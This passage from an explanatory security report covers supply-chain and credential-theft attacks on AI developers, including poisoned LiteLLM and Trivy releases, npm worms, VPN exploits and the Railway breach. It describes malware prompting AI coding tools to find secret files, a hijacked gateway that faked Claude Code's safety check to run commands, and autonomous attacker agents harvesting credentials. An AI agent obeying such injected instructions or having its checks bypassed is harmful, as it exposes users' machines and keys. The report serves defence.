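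The attack on TanStack also let the attackers hack a developer of Nx, a tool for building software. They then published a tampered version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code. It was available for 18 minutes on 18 May, according to Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). Many editors update their extensions automatically, so developers could receive it in that time without doing anything. The tampered version worked like the real extension while it fetched a program that stole credentials.

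One infected machine belonged to an employee of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* describes how the attackers used credentials from that machine to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. They had reached this code from a poisoned web library, by way of two developers' computers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached* (2026) quotes GitHub's security chief as saying there was no evidence of impact on customer information stored outside those repositories.

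### Faster harvesting

A stolen credential is useful only until its owner revokes it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 8 September 2026 describes a criminal who broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to collect thousands of credentials from other organisations in under six hours. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files to build a group of agents there, which scanned for vulnerable systems and gathered credentials from them. The agents fixed technical problems and changed IP addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's cloud.

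This campaign did not start on a laptop. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered it significant because of how quickly and independently the agents carried out known techniques. Google has not seen criminals run an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, but a company that takes a day to revoke its exposed keys is already too slow for an attacker who needs six hours.

Google separately found an exposed server running a system named Recon, which it describes as a move from passive infostealers to "offensive agentic harvesting". Someone has to run an infostealer, whereas Recon's agents were designed to look for weaknesses and collect secrets themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the server later ran a dashboard that organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys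 for cloud and AI services. The number of victims could be much smaller, since one developer's machine can hold dozens of secrets.

### The chance of at least one infection

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI developer has 500 machines and that each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that none is compromised is 0.995^500, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 92%.

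Halving the risk for each machine only brings this down to 71%. Reducing the number of machines that can reach the weights helps much more. If only 20 of the 500 can, the chance that an intruder compromises at least one of them is 1 − 0.995^20, about 10%. If all 500 could, the company would have to make each one 25 times safer to get the same result. The 10% figure holds only if the other 480 machines have no indirect path to the weights, such as a build server whose scripts all their users can edit.

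Real infections are not independent, because one tampered extension can reach many machines within a few minutes. For the same average number of infections, the company would have more years with no infections and some years with many. The 0.5% rate is also an assumption.

### Managed devices, hardware keys and remote environments

On a managed device, the company controls which software can run, installs updates and watches for malware. A list of approved software would probably have stopped the game cheats and the fake codecs that come with pirated films. A rule against installing newly published packages works because other people often discover a malicious version quickly. Mistral's tampered libraries were online for only a few hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. The rule also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

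Researchers have more reason than most employees to resent such controls. They want to test code on the day someone publishes it, and they may need administrator rights to install drivers or build their own tools. If the company grants every request for an exception, the people with access to its most valuable systems may end up with the least protected machines.

A company can also keep SSH keys in a security chip or on a USB device, so that malware cannot copy them. As with bound sessions, malware on the machine can still request signatures, but requiring a touch for every signature makes this harder. Someone who starts hundreds of jobs a day will not want to touch a device each time, and if one touch allows signatures for an hour, malware can request them during that hour too. This hardware does not protect an ordinary API key, because the program has to send the key itself. Okta recommends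 replacing such keys with short-lived tokens where the service allows it, and keeping the longer-lived token that renews them in the system's keychain or a password manager.

With a remote development environment, the code, credentials and coding agent are on a server, and the laptop mostly displays the editor. An infostealer that copies files from the laptop therefore gets much less. The company can give each project a separate environment with only the credentials it needs, so an agent that runs a malicious script there exposes one project instead of everything the researcher can open. An intruder who controls the laptop can still get into the environment through the laptop's session. Editor extensions can also run on the server, where a tampered one may be able to read the credentials.

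These environments cost money, respond more slowly on a poor connection and don't work offline. They also limit how researchers can set up their tools. A researcher frustrated by the restrictions may copy an API key to her own computer for an afternoon to try a new tool. The key is then on a machine the company doesn't control, much like the Paradox.ai developer's personal computer.

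## VPN gateways, firewalls and exposed model servers

An engineer who keeps her code and credentials on a remote server still has to reach it from home. Many companies provide a VPN gateway for this, a device that checks her login and then carries her traffic into the company's network over an encrypted connection. A firewall controls which other traffic may enter or leave the network. Both are edge devices, which means they sit at the network's border and anyone on the internet can contact them.

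A VPN gateway has to be reachable from the internet because its users connect from homes and hotels whose addresses the company can't know in advance. It therefore has to process messages before it can authenticate their senders. A flaw in the code that handles those messages may let an attacker in without a password or second factor.

Monitoring software on company laptops records which programs run and raises an alarm when one behaves strangely. Companies usually can't install it on an edge device, which is a closed product with its own operating system. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report on the break-ins it investigates, explains that manufacturers keep this operating system minimal to leave computing power for traffic. The device's storage often holds little beyond settings and essential programs, so investigators find few traces. Companies also tend to delay updates because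 the whole office may depend on the device staying on.

Faster updates would help only some of the victims. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of the same report (Kutscher, 2026), gives an estimated average "time to exploit" of minus seven days, meaning that attackers were, on average, using a flaw a week before the manufacturer released a patch.

### From a leaked token to the company directory

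Citrix's NetScaler, which many companies use for remote access, had two flaws that leaked session tokens. They became known as Citrix Bleed (2023) and CitrixBleed 2 (2025).

After an employee logs in, the NetScaler keeps her session token in memory so it can recognise her next request. With either flaw, an attacker could send a malformed request without logging in and get back a piece of the device's memory. The attacker repeated this until a piece contained a token, then used the token to get in without the employee's password or second factor.

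The attacker now had the employee's access to internal applications or a remote desktop. In the 2023 cases that Mandiant investigated, intruders then searched the company directory, which stores its accounts and permissions. They copied passwords from the memory of Windows machines and used them to log in to other machines. An intruder who obtains a directory administrator's password this way can take over most accounts in the company.

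Citrix released a patch for the first flaw on 10 October 2023, but Mandiant found attacks dating back to late August. The patch stopped the leak but did not cancel the tokens that attackers already had, so companies also had to end every open session. Companies could not easily tell whether anyone had taken a token, because the device did not log the malformed requests. In November 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported, based on information from Boeing, that criminals using the LockBit ransomware had entered Boeing's parts and distribution business through the flaw. Citrix patched the second flaw in June 2025, and CISA confirmed the next month that attackers were exploiting it.

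An attacker who takes over a VPN device gets more than a single employee's session. Mandiant describes a Chinese espionage group, UNC5221, that used two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product within three months in 2025. The group installed a backdoor that stayed in the device's memory, checked incoming traffic after decryption, and ran instructions hidden in any message that began with a certain marker. The group also deleted traces of the break-in from the disk.

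It then found working credentials in the device's own configuration files and used them to log in to the VPN as an employee would. It searched log files and internal documentation for plaintext passwords. In one case it reached a backup machine, exported a copy of the system that managed the victim's most powerful credentials, and uploaded it to cloud storage. It could then extract the credentials outside the victim's network, where the victim could not detect this.

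The invented company removed the training credential from its build server, but an old backup may still contain it. If nobody has replaced the credential, an intruder who gets in through the VPN gateway could find it there and use it.

Some attackers need little malware. Mandiant found that another Chinese group, UNC5807, used the traffic-recording functions built into network devices to copy data as it passed through. Some older protocols send passwords unencrypted, so the group could read them in the recordings and use them to move further into the network.

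Google Cloud describes a related intrusion, in which attackers linked to UNC5221 copied source code and stayed undetected for at least 18 months. They had installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on the servers that managed the victim's virtual machines. Neither this account nor Mandiant's account of UNC5221 mentions model weights. That is weak evidence that weights were safe, since Mandiant removes details that could identify its clients and victims may not know what they lost. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM has stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. These cases document the route from an edge device to source code and powerful credentials, but the last step to model weights is inferred from how AI developers store them.

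### How many breaches begin at the edge

Two large counts for 2026 attribute nearly a third of intrusions to exploited software flaws, but both include flaws of every kind. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts the share at 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026) and include more than 22,000 confirmed breaches (ThaiCERT, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*). Mandiant's figure is 32% of its 2025 investigations in which it could identify how the attackers got in. The three flaws it saw most often were in business web servers from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, so much of that 32% did not involve VPNs or firewalls.

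In Verizon's 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of exploitation cases, up from 3% a year earlier, and organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, SecurityWeek reported. Exploitation was the way in for 20% of all breaches in that edition, according to the security company Tenable, so edge devices and VPNs accounted for roughly 4% of the total. If their 22% share of exploitation cases also held in the 2026 edition, they would account for about 7% of breaches, but that share may well have changed.

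The true share is probably somewhat higher, because investigators can't count entries that left no logs. They may also record an intrusion under stolen credentials when the intruder stole a password from a VPN device and logged in with it a month later.

### Model servers that anyone can use

Companies that work with AI have exposed new machines to the internet, often by accident. Ollama, for example, is a free program that turns an ordinary computer into a model server. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and does not require a login. Someone who wants to share the model with colleagues can change a setting so that it accepts requests from other computers. If the computer has a public internet address and no firewall, strangers can use the model too, without exploiting any flaw.

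*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) measured how much interest attackers take in common mistakes, such as a model server without a login. Cohen and Fogel, who work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, imitated these mistakes with a honeypot, a decoy that records whoever attacks it. It recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They give the average as 972 a day, which fits a study of 36 days, but they also write that the study lasted 40 days, which would make the average 875.

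The study takes its name from one operation found in the traffic. The operators apparently picked targets from public search engines that list machines reachable from the internet, such as Shodan and Censys. They tested the server with placeholder API keys, listed its models and checked the quality of its answers, on average two to eight hours after scanning activity. They sold access to models through a website, silver.inc.

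The 35,000 sessions did not all come from this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, and Cohen and Fogel did not establish a connection between the two. An exposed MCP server can be more dangerous than an exposed model because it may let a caller read files, query a database or run commands on the company's systems. All the sessions were against a decoy, so the study measures how often attackers try, but not how many companies have such servers exposed or how many lost anything. Requiring a login would have stopped most of the activity the study describes.

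### The LiteLLM gateway flaw

A login gives less protection when the software that checks it has flaws. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source model gateway, software that routes requests to several model providers. A company stores its provider keys in the gateway and gives each employee a separate gateway key, so it can set budgets and withdraw access in one place. An intruder who controls the gateway gets all the provider keys. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, the intruder can also read the prompts and responses that pass through the gateway, which may include source code and customer data.

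The LiteLLM gateway let administrators write short programs to inspect requests, for instance to remove personal data, and try them out on a test page. It ran these programs on its own server. As a safeguard, it searched their text for forbidden words, but an attacker could write a program that assembled those words only while running. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40217* (10 April 2026), the public record of the flaw, describes the result as the ability to run arbitrary code. The official version of LiteLLM for Docker, a common way to package software, ran with full administrator rights, so that code could read any secret on the server.

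Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports that the company's honeypots received 569 requests aimed at the flaw between 15 April and 24 May. Of these, 520 were identical, harmless tests sent on the first day to check whether the key worked and the server would run the code. Attempts to steal environment variables or run commands came in May, in much smaller numbers.

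Most of the requests also included a guess at the master key, which gives full control of the gateway. Attackers tried 47 values, including the example key from LiteLLM's documentation, evidently to find companies that had copied the example and never changed it. Zenity repeated two of the captured attacks on a vulnerable gateway in its laboratory, and one returned a secret the researchers had planted.

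At least one attacker used the flaw against a real company. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, Google and Mandiant found that the attacker had turned ordinary gateway keys into administrator credentials. The technical descriptions seem to differ, because they say CVE-2026-40217 lets an attacker run code, while two other flaws give an ordinary user administrator rights. Obsidian's research suggests how both accounts can be true. On older versions, a user could create a key with permissions the user did not have, and use it to reach the page that ran code. That code could then read the master key. The attacker may have done this, but the article does not give the steps.

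Obsidian had reported all three flaws in February. LiteLLM restricted the code-running pages to administrators within days, but did not finish fixing the code check until 15 April, the day the first test requests reached Zenity's honeypots. That fix appeared in a stable release a week later, and the release of 25 April fixed the last flaw.

Obsidian also demonstrated an attack in the opposite direction, from the gateway to a developer's laptop. Its researchers took over a LiteLLM gateway between the coding agent Claude Code and its model. They replaced the model's answer with their own command and altered the agent's safety check so that the command appeared harmless. Although the developer had typed only "hello", the researchers gained control of the laptop. An access graph should therefore include an arrow from the gateway to every laptop whose agent uses it.

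Other flaws in LiteLLM gave attackers similar openings in 2026. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting one in a page for testing MCP servers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that anyone with a valid gateway key could run commands, and that researchers at Horizon3.ai had removed the need for a key by combining the flaw with one in another program. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes a flaw in the code that checks API keys, which has to handle each request before it has verified the caller. In October, the security company Check Point described another flaw that let any user redirect the gateway's requests to an outside server and capture the provider keys, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*.

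That same month, LiteLLM itself suffered an intrusion that went much like the Citrix attacks. The company found an unfamiliar user account in its own gateway, which it had left open to the internet. It believes the intruder took engineers' GitHub tokens from the gateway's logs and used them to publish a poisoned release, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The tokens were in the logs because the gateway recorded model responses, and Claude Code sometimes included a user's token in one. LiteLLM suspected, but had not confirmed, that the intruder got in through a recently patched flaw. The company said it had contained the incident (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, *Contained*, 2026), but has since acknowledged that some assumptions in its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete.

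### Replacing the VPN

A company can use per-application access instead of a single gateway to its whole network. A proxy in front of each internal application verifies the user's identity with the identity provider, and often checks whether the company manages the device. An engineer who opens the code repository is connected only to the repository. Google Cloud recommends such proxies for administrative pages. A proxy in front of a LiteLLM gateway would have kept strangers from trying default keys on it, provided that the gateway served only employees and internal programs.

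This change makes the identity provider even more important. In Google Cloud's own figures, identity problems opened most intrusions into cloud services and online software, and exploited flaws opened only 2%. These figures are weak evidence against the change, because cloud services rarely sit behind a VPN device and the 2% is therefore a poor measure of the risk from those devices. Many VPN gateways also rely on the identity provider to check logins. A company that keeps such a gateway is exposed to both stolen logins and flaws in the device, and replacing it removes only the second risk.

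The proxy also faces the internet and can have flaws too. If a cloud provider runs it, the provider can patch it for everyone within hours, but a single flaw could expose all of its customers, as the Entra ID flaw could have. Moving every application behind a proxy takes time, and old research tools designed for use on a shared network may not work there.

The switch makes sense for most AI developers, especially if they use passkeys and bind sessions to managed devices. How much it limits an intruder depends on which application they reach, since the build server gives access to other systems and the staff calendar may not.

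## Build servers and package publishing tokens

A build server runs outsiders' code many times a day, even if no outsider can connect to it. When the engineer in the invented company changes a program, the build server starts a clean temporary machine, called a runner, and copies the program onto it. The runner downloads the packages the program uses, most of them written by people outside the company, then tests the program, builds the finished version and publishes it.

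A build server needs a credential for nearly every step. It has to read the company's private code and publish the result to a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Often it also has to install the program on the company's cloud servers, and if the tests call a commercial model, it needs an API key. Few employees hold all of these credentials. The server usually receives them as environment variables, which any program in the same job can read, including a charting package that doesn't need them.

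Packages depend on other packages, so a small one can end up in thousands of programs whose developers have never heard of it. A laptop may keep the same copy of a package for months, but a runner starts empty and usually installs every package again. Unless the company has fixed the version, the runner installs the newest one.

A malicious release can therefore infect build jobs even if it is online only briefly. Suppose a company runs 20 jobs a day at random times, and each installs the newest version of a package. If a malicious version is online for 40 minutes, the expected number of infected jobs is 20 × 40/1,440, or about 0.56. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − e^(−0.56), or about 43%. With 200 jobs a day, that chance is over 99%.

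### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program that searches software for known vulnerabilities, and many companies run it on their build servers. According to Aqua Security (2026), which maintains Trivy, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub in late February 2026 and stole a privileged access token. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on 1 March. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP, which would attack TanStack two months later, used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, those credentials were highly likely to be the token stolen in February, which would mean that nobody had properly revoked it.

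The malicious version was online for about three hours. The attackers also tampered with the official add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. Users choose a version of the add-on by its tag, a label that the project can move to different code. Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy* reports that the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to code that stole credentials. Companies that requested an old, trusted version by one of those tags got the malware instead.

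LiteLLM, the model gateway, used Trivy to scan its own software. Its build server installed the scanner automatically, and HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that LiteLLM had not pinned the version. The attackers used the poisoned scanner, which could read the build server's environment, to steal LiteLLM's PyPI publishing tokens, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack*. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs told ITPro that TeamPCP deliberately chose security tools because they run where there are many credentials.

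On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who inspected it there would have found nothing wrong. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program.

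The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. It also tried to place a privileged program on every machine in a Kubernetes cluster, the kind of system OpenAI uses for research.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon traced such a crash to the package. He published his findings through the company FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch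 took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the two versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. An alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. Dholakia and Jaff write in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. LiteLLM tells customers to check anything they installed up to 16:00, which seems wise because the sources disagree. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its packages.

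Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, lost its tokens in the same way as LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of the package to the same exposure through Trivy, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates them to 27 March.

### The stolen archive

In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock published an analysis of an archive that it attributes to the March attack on LiteLLM. The 153-gigabyte archive contained 433,909 files. Hudson Rock matched 118,829 copies of data from build runners to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. Screenshots showed cloud keys and AI providers' API keys that the malware had captured while jobs were running. Hudson Rock would not disclose how it had obtained the archive.

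Another security company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations in a separate dataset of about 434,000 files. It stressed that it had counted exposures, not confirmed breaches. A stolen key may have expired or may open only a test system, and the thieves may never have tried it.

One large American technology company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced its exposed credentials. He tested them months after the theft, as the company's disclosure policy allowed, and almost every one still worked.

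Some companies may not know that they are in the archive. The 118,829 files that Hudson Rock matched are about 27% of the total, and many of the others contain passwords or keys with nothing to identify the owner. An email address does not always identify the right company either. One file contained an address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers named in it belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

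Reports have also linked the LiteLLM attack to the hack of Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories. If these reports are right, a poisoned vulnerability scanner led to the compromise of LiteLLM, a model gateway, then to the hack of Mercor, and finally to the information that reportedly helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview. But Help Net Security's account of the archive does not mention Mercor, and the link is best treated as unconfirmed.

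### Packages that spread themselves

TeamPCP used LiteLLM's publishing tokens to poison LiteLLM. Malware can automate this, using each victim's tokens to poison that victim's packages.

In August 2025, attackers stole an npm publishing token for the build tool Nx through a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub jobs, and used it to release malicious versions of Nx. When a developer installed one, it searched the machine for credentials and for AI command-line tools such as Claude Code or Gemini. If it found such a tool, it prompted the tool to list files likely to contain secrets. A language model can recognise an unusually named password file that ordinary malware could miss because it searches only for file names its author thought of in advance. The malware then uploaded what it had found to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

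Unlike the Nx malware, Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, published itself in other packages. Once it was on a developer's machine or a runner, it looked for an npm token and checked which packages the token could publish. It then added itself to those packages and released new versions. When someone with a publishing token installed one of these versions, the malware spread to their packages too. CISA counted more than 500 affected packages.

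Such a worm grows if each stolen token leads, on average, to more than one other. If each leads to three, one token becomes 3^5, or 243, after five rounds. A second wave infected 754 packages in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025). Google Cloud investigated a case from the second half of 2025 in which malicious npm packages installed a GitHub runner on the victim's system. The attackers could then regain access by sending the runner a job, as they would with an ordinary build server.

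TeamPCP released its own npm worm, CanisterWorm, in March 2026, between its attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. On 11 May the security company Aikido discovered another worm, which became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM reports that it published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The affected packages included TanStack, and this worm infected the two OpenAI employees' machines. One of the PyPI packages was Mistral's official client library. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of using that library. The Hacker News also listed Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model outputs, among the victims.

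### Pinned versions and delayed updates

A company can pin a package so that its build server always installs one chosen version. Pinning Trivy's main program would have kept the malicious release off LiteLLM's build server. But a version number or tag is not always enough, since the attackers changed the code behind the add-on's tags. A safer pin uses a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails.

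PyPI had a related weakness because it let projects add files to a release long after publishing it. A release can contain several files, such as one for Windows and one for Linux. Someone with a stolen publishing token could therefore have added a malicious file to a version that companies had trusted for years. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases older than 14 days, according to an announcement quoted by Willison. PyPI knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the weakness.

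Someone has to keep pinned versions up to date. A company that pinned its LiteLLM gateway in January 2026 and never updated it would have avoided all three poisoned releases that year, but it would still be running a version with the flaws that attackers exploited that spring.

A company can also wait before it installs anything new, as OpenAI was starting to do when the TanStack malware reached it. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious releases of both Trivy and LiteLLM, but not the compromised Trivy add-on, where the malware carried the labels of old versions. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and the malicious LiteLLM release in March might have lasted longer if the attackers had tested it better. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that when attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October, several security companies noticed within six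 minutes. These companies scan new releases as they appear, so waiting can work even if every customer does it.

It also helps to run the scanner in a separate job without the publishing token, because Trivy needs to read the code but not to publish packages. After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release process with isolated environments.

### Publishing without a stored token

PyPI's Trusted Publishing lets a project publish packages without keeping a publishing token on its build server, where a thief could steal it. It works like the workload identity federation described earlier. The project specifies which repository and automated job may publish its package, and PyPI gives that job an upload token that expires within minutes. Telnyx switched to Trusted Publishing after its compromise, according to Akamai. Removing stored tokens also slows worms that use them to spread.

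Attackers then target the job that PyPI trusts, because anyone who can change that job can publish. Companies face the same problem when they let build jobs log in to their cloud accounts without stored keys. Google Cloud describes attackers who used language models to automate their search for credentials, starting on a developer's machine. The attackers then abused the trust between a build service and a cloud platform, and had full control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours.

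LiteLLM moved to Trusted Publishing after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project also ran releases from a private repository, signed its Docker images during the release process, and allowed only an account tied to a particular office laptop to publish. Even so, on 21 October the release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

LiteLLM's full analysis of the attack traces it to a leaked master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the analysis. In May, someone at LiteLLM had put a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. LiteLLM had first believed that the attacker found its engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs of its gateway, and published the full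 analysis two days later.

On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed it only to propose code changes, but it was the organisation owner's personal token and gave control of every repository. The attacker used it to run build jobs that leaked more secrets, and obtained two other engineers' tokens.

With these tokens, the attacker turned off the protection on the release job and pointed the job at a repository called Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. The attacker then started the release from one account, approved it from another and deleted the logs from a third. PyPI's check could not stop the release because the request came from the right job. The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times, though that count probably includes automated copies and scans as well as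 victims. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

Two people were supposed to approve each release, but the attacker had both people's tokens. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had also relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day. The original rule might have stopped the attack, although someone with the owner's token may have been able to remove it.

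In November LiteLLM also replaced the stored key it used to sign releases with a short-lived identity. This leaves no stored signing key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October release, which LiteLLM's own release process signed.

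## Cloud platforms that store customers' secrets

LiteLLM's customers run the gateway themselves, so at least they know which machine holds their provider keys. Many smaller companies run almost no machines and pay a hosting platform such as Railway or Vercel to take their code from GitHub, build it and keep the program online. Others pay an inference platform such as Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models on rented servers and charges for requests.

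A hosted program that calls a language model needs an API key. The customer types the key into a settings page, and the platform stores it and passes it to the program as an environment variable whenever the program starts. Most programs also need a database password, and many need credentials for cloud storage or payments. A platform with a million customers can hold several million working credentials for services it doesn't own. Someone who breaks into the platform can use them without breaking into the customers' own systems.

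### Why the platform must be able to decrypt

A website can store a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself, because it only needs to check that the password entered at login produces the same hash. But a hosting platform can't store only a hash of a customer's API key. The customer's program has to send the exact key to the model provider, so the platform must be able to recover it.

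Platforms therefore encrypt customers' variables before storing them in a database. When a customer's program starts, a deployment machine fetches the encrypted variables, gets them decrypted and passes them to the program. This has to work at any hour with nobody present, because programs crash and restart, and the platform starts extra copies when traffic rises. So some machine always has permission to decrypt customers' variables without human approval.

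Like the invented company's encrypted weights, the variables are safe from someone who steals a disk, but not from an intruder who controls a machine allowed to decrypt them. Keeping the encryption key in special hardware doesn't change this, because the intruder can use the hardware to decrypt the variables, just as the deployment machine routinely does.

Railway offers "sealed" variables, which nobody can read back from the settings page once the customer has saved them. This helps if someone steals a customer's Railway login. But Railway's documentation says the platform still supplies sealed values to builds and deployments, so it must be able to decrypt them. It also advises customers to keep their Railway access tokens in sealed variables or in their build service's secret store, so the variables can include credentials for controlling the customer's Railway projects.

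In April 2026, an attacker decrypted variables that Vercel's customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel gave stronger protection only to marked variables, and a customer in a hurry could easily leave a key unmarked. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, four days before an intruder got into Railway.

### Five links at Railway

Railway's engineers noticed the intruder at 13:58 UTC on 20 October 2026, six and a half hours after the first exploit at 07:28, according to the company's *Incident Report: October 21st Security Attack* (2026).

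The Railway breach hit a build host, a machine that builds several customers' programs at once. Hosting platforms have to let strangers run code on such machines because that is the service they sell, so they rely on isolation to keep each build away from the others and from the host's own files. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw to "partially escape filesystem isolation", in Railway's words, quoted in TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges*. The intruder could then read some of the host's files, including a credential that build servers use to log in to a few internal systems.

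Railway had meant the credential only for jobs such as uploading container images, the packaged form of a finished program. The intruder tried it on other systems and failed. Those failures could have served as a warning, since a build server has no reason to try its credential on systems it doesn't use.

The intruder then tried Temporal, the system that coordinates Railway's internal tasks. Temporal runs multi-step jobs, such as building and then deploying a program, and records each step so that it can resume after a failure. It accepted the build credential as belonging to a trusted client. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, this gave the intruder the stored histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code.

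The intruder searched the source code for another way in and found a misconfigured identity binding in the deployment pipeline. An identity binding is a rule about which program may act as which machine identity. Like the administrator's rule in workload identity federation, it can be misconfigured, for example by accepting a whole group of programs when only one needs access. The intruder used this binding to obtain temporary cloud credentials. Their short lifetime probably did little to limit the intruder, who could keep requesting new ones.

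The intruder used the temporary credentials to get into more internal systems, including a machine that held a credential for decrypting customers' variables. The intruder also found the credentials for the production database where Railway kept the encrypted values, and so could both retrieve and decrypt them.

According to the database logs, the intruder searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys, and favoured customers who had stored many variables. Developers give these variables obvious names, such as ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, which Anthropic's guide recommends, so a thief can find the valuable ones without decrypting everything first. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that some attempts targeted credentials for cloud platforms, databases and payment systems.

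The attack lasted until 09:24 UTC on 21 October, about 26 hours after the first exploit. Railway was unaware of it for the first quarter of that time. TechRadar describes the attack as a battle between bots. Railway called the response a "contest of agent speed" and believes the attacker used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, but it has not published the evidence for this.

### What the intruder took

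Railway says the intruder obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000. (A workspace is the area where a customer keeps its projects.) The number of customers who lost a usable key may be much lower. The percentage implies that Railway has about 5.4 million workspaces. The intruder was selecting by name and size, so the share may be low more because of the intruder's choices than because of any barrier inside Railway.

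The intruder also took tokens that Railway uses to act in 1,852 users' accounts on other services, including GitHub OAuth tokens and keys for AI agents. Inc. Russia reports that Railway reset the tokens and found no evidence that the intruder had downloaded customers' code repositories or entered their databases.

Thieves used the stolen keys to run up an estimated $740,000 in charges with AI providers. That averages only $7.40 across 100,000 workspaces, so the losses must have fallen on a much smaller number of customers. iTnews reports that Amazon and Google have begun refunds, while OpenAI and SpaceXAI are reviewing claims one by one. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, is keeping its no-refund policy. Anthropic was still in discussions when Railway published its report. Railway has promised to cover any charges the providers don't refund.

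The $740,000 covers only AI use. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) mentions a claim on social media that someone stole $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys stored on Railway. Nobody has independently verified the claim.

The response also disrupted customers. Railway first warned them on 22 October, and it told all of them to replace their keys, although at least 98% turned out to be unaffected. It had little choice, because it did not yet know which variables the intruder had read. It also suspended deployments, which in effect froze customers' websites and applications, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed in UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*. A program normally gets a new key when it restarts, so a customer who revoked the old key immediately might have had no way to supply a new one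 while deployments were suspended.

### The link to remove

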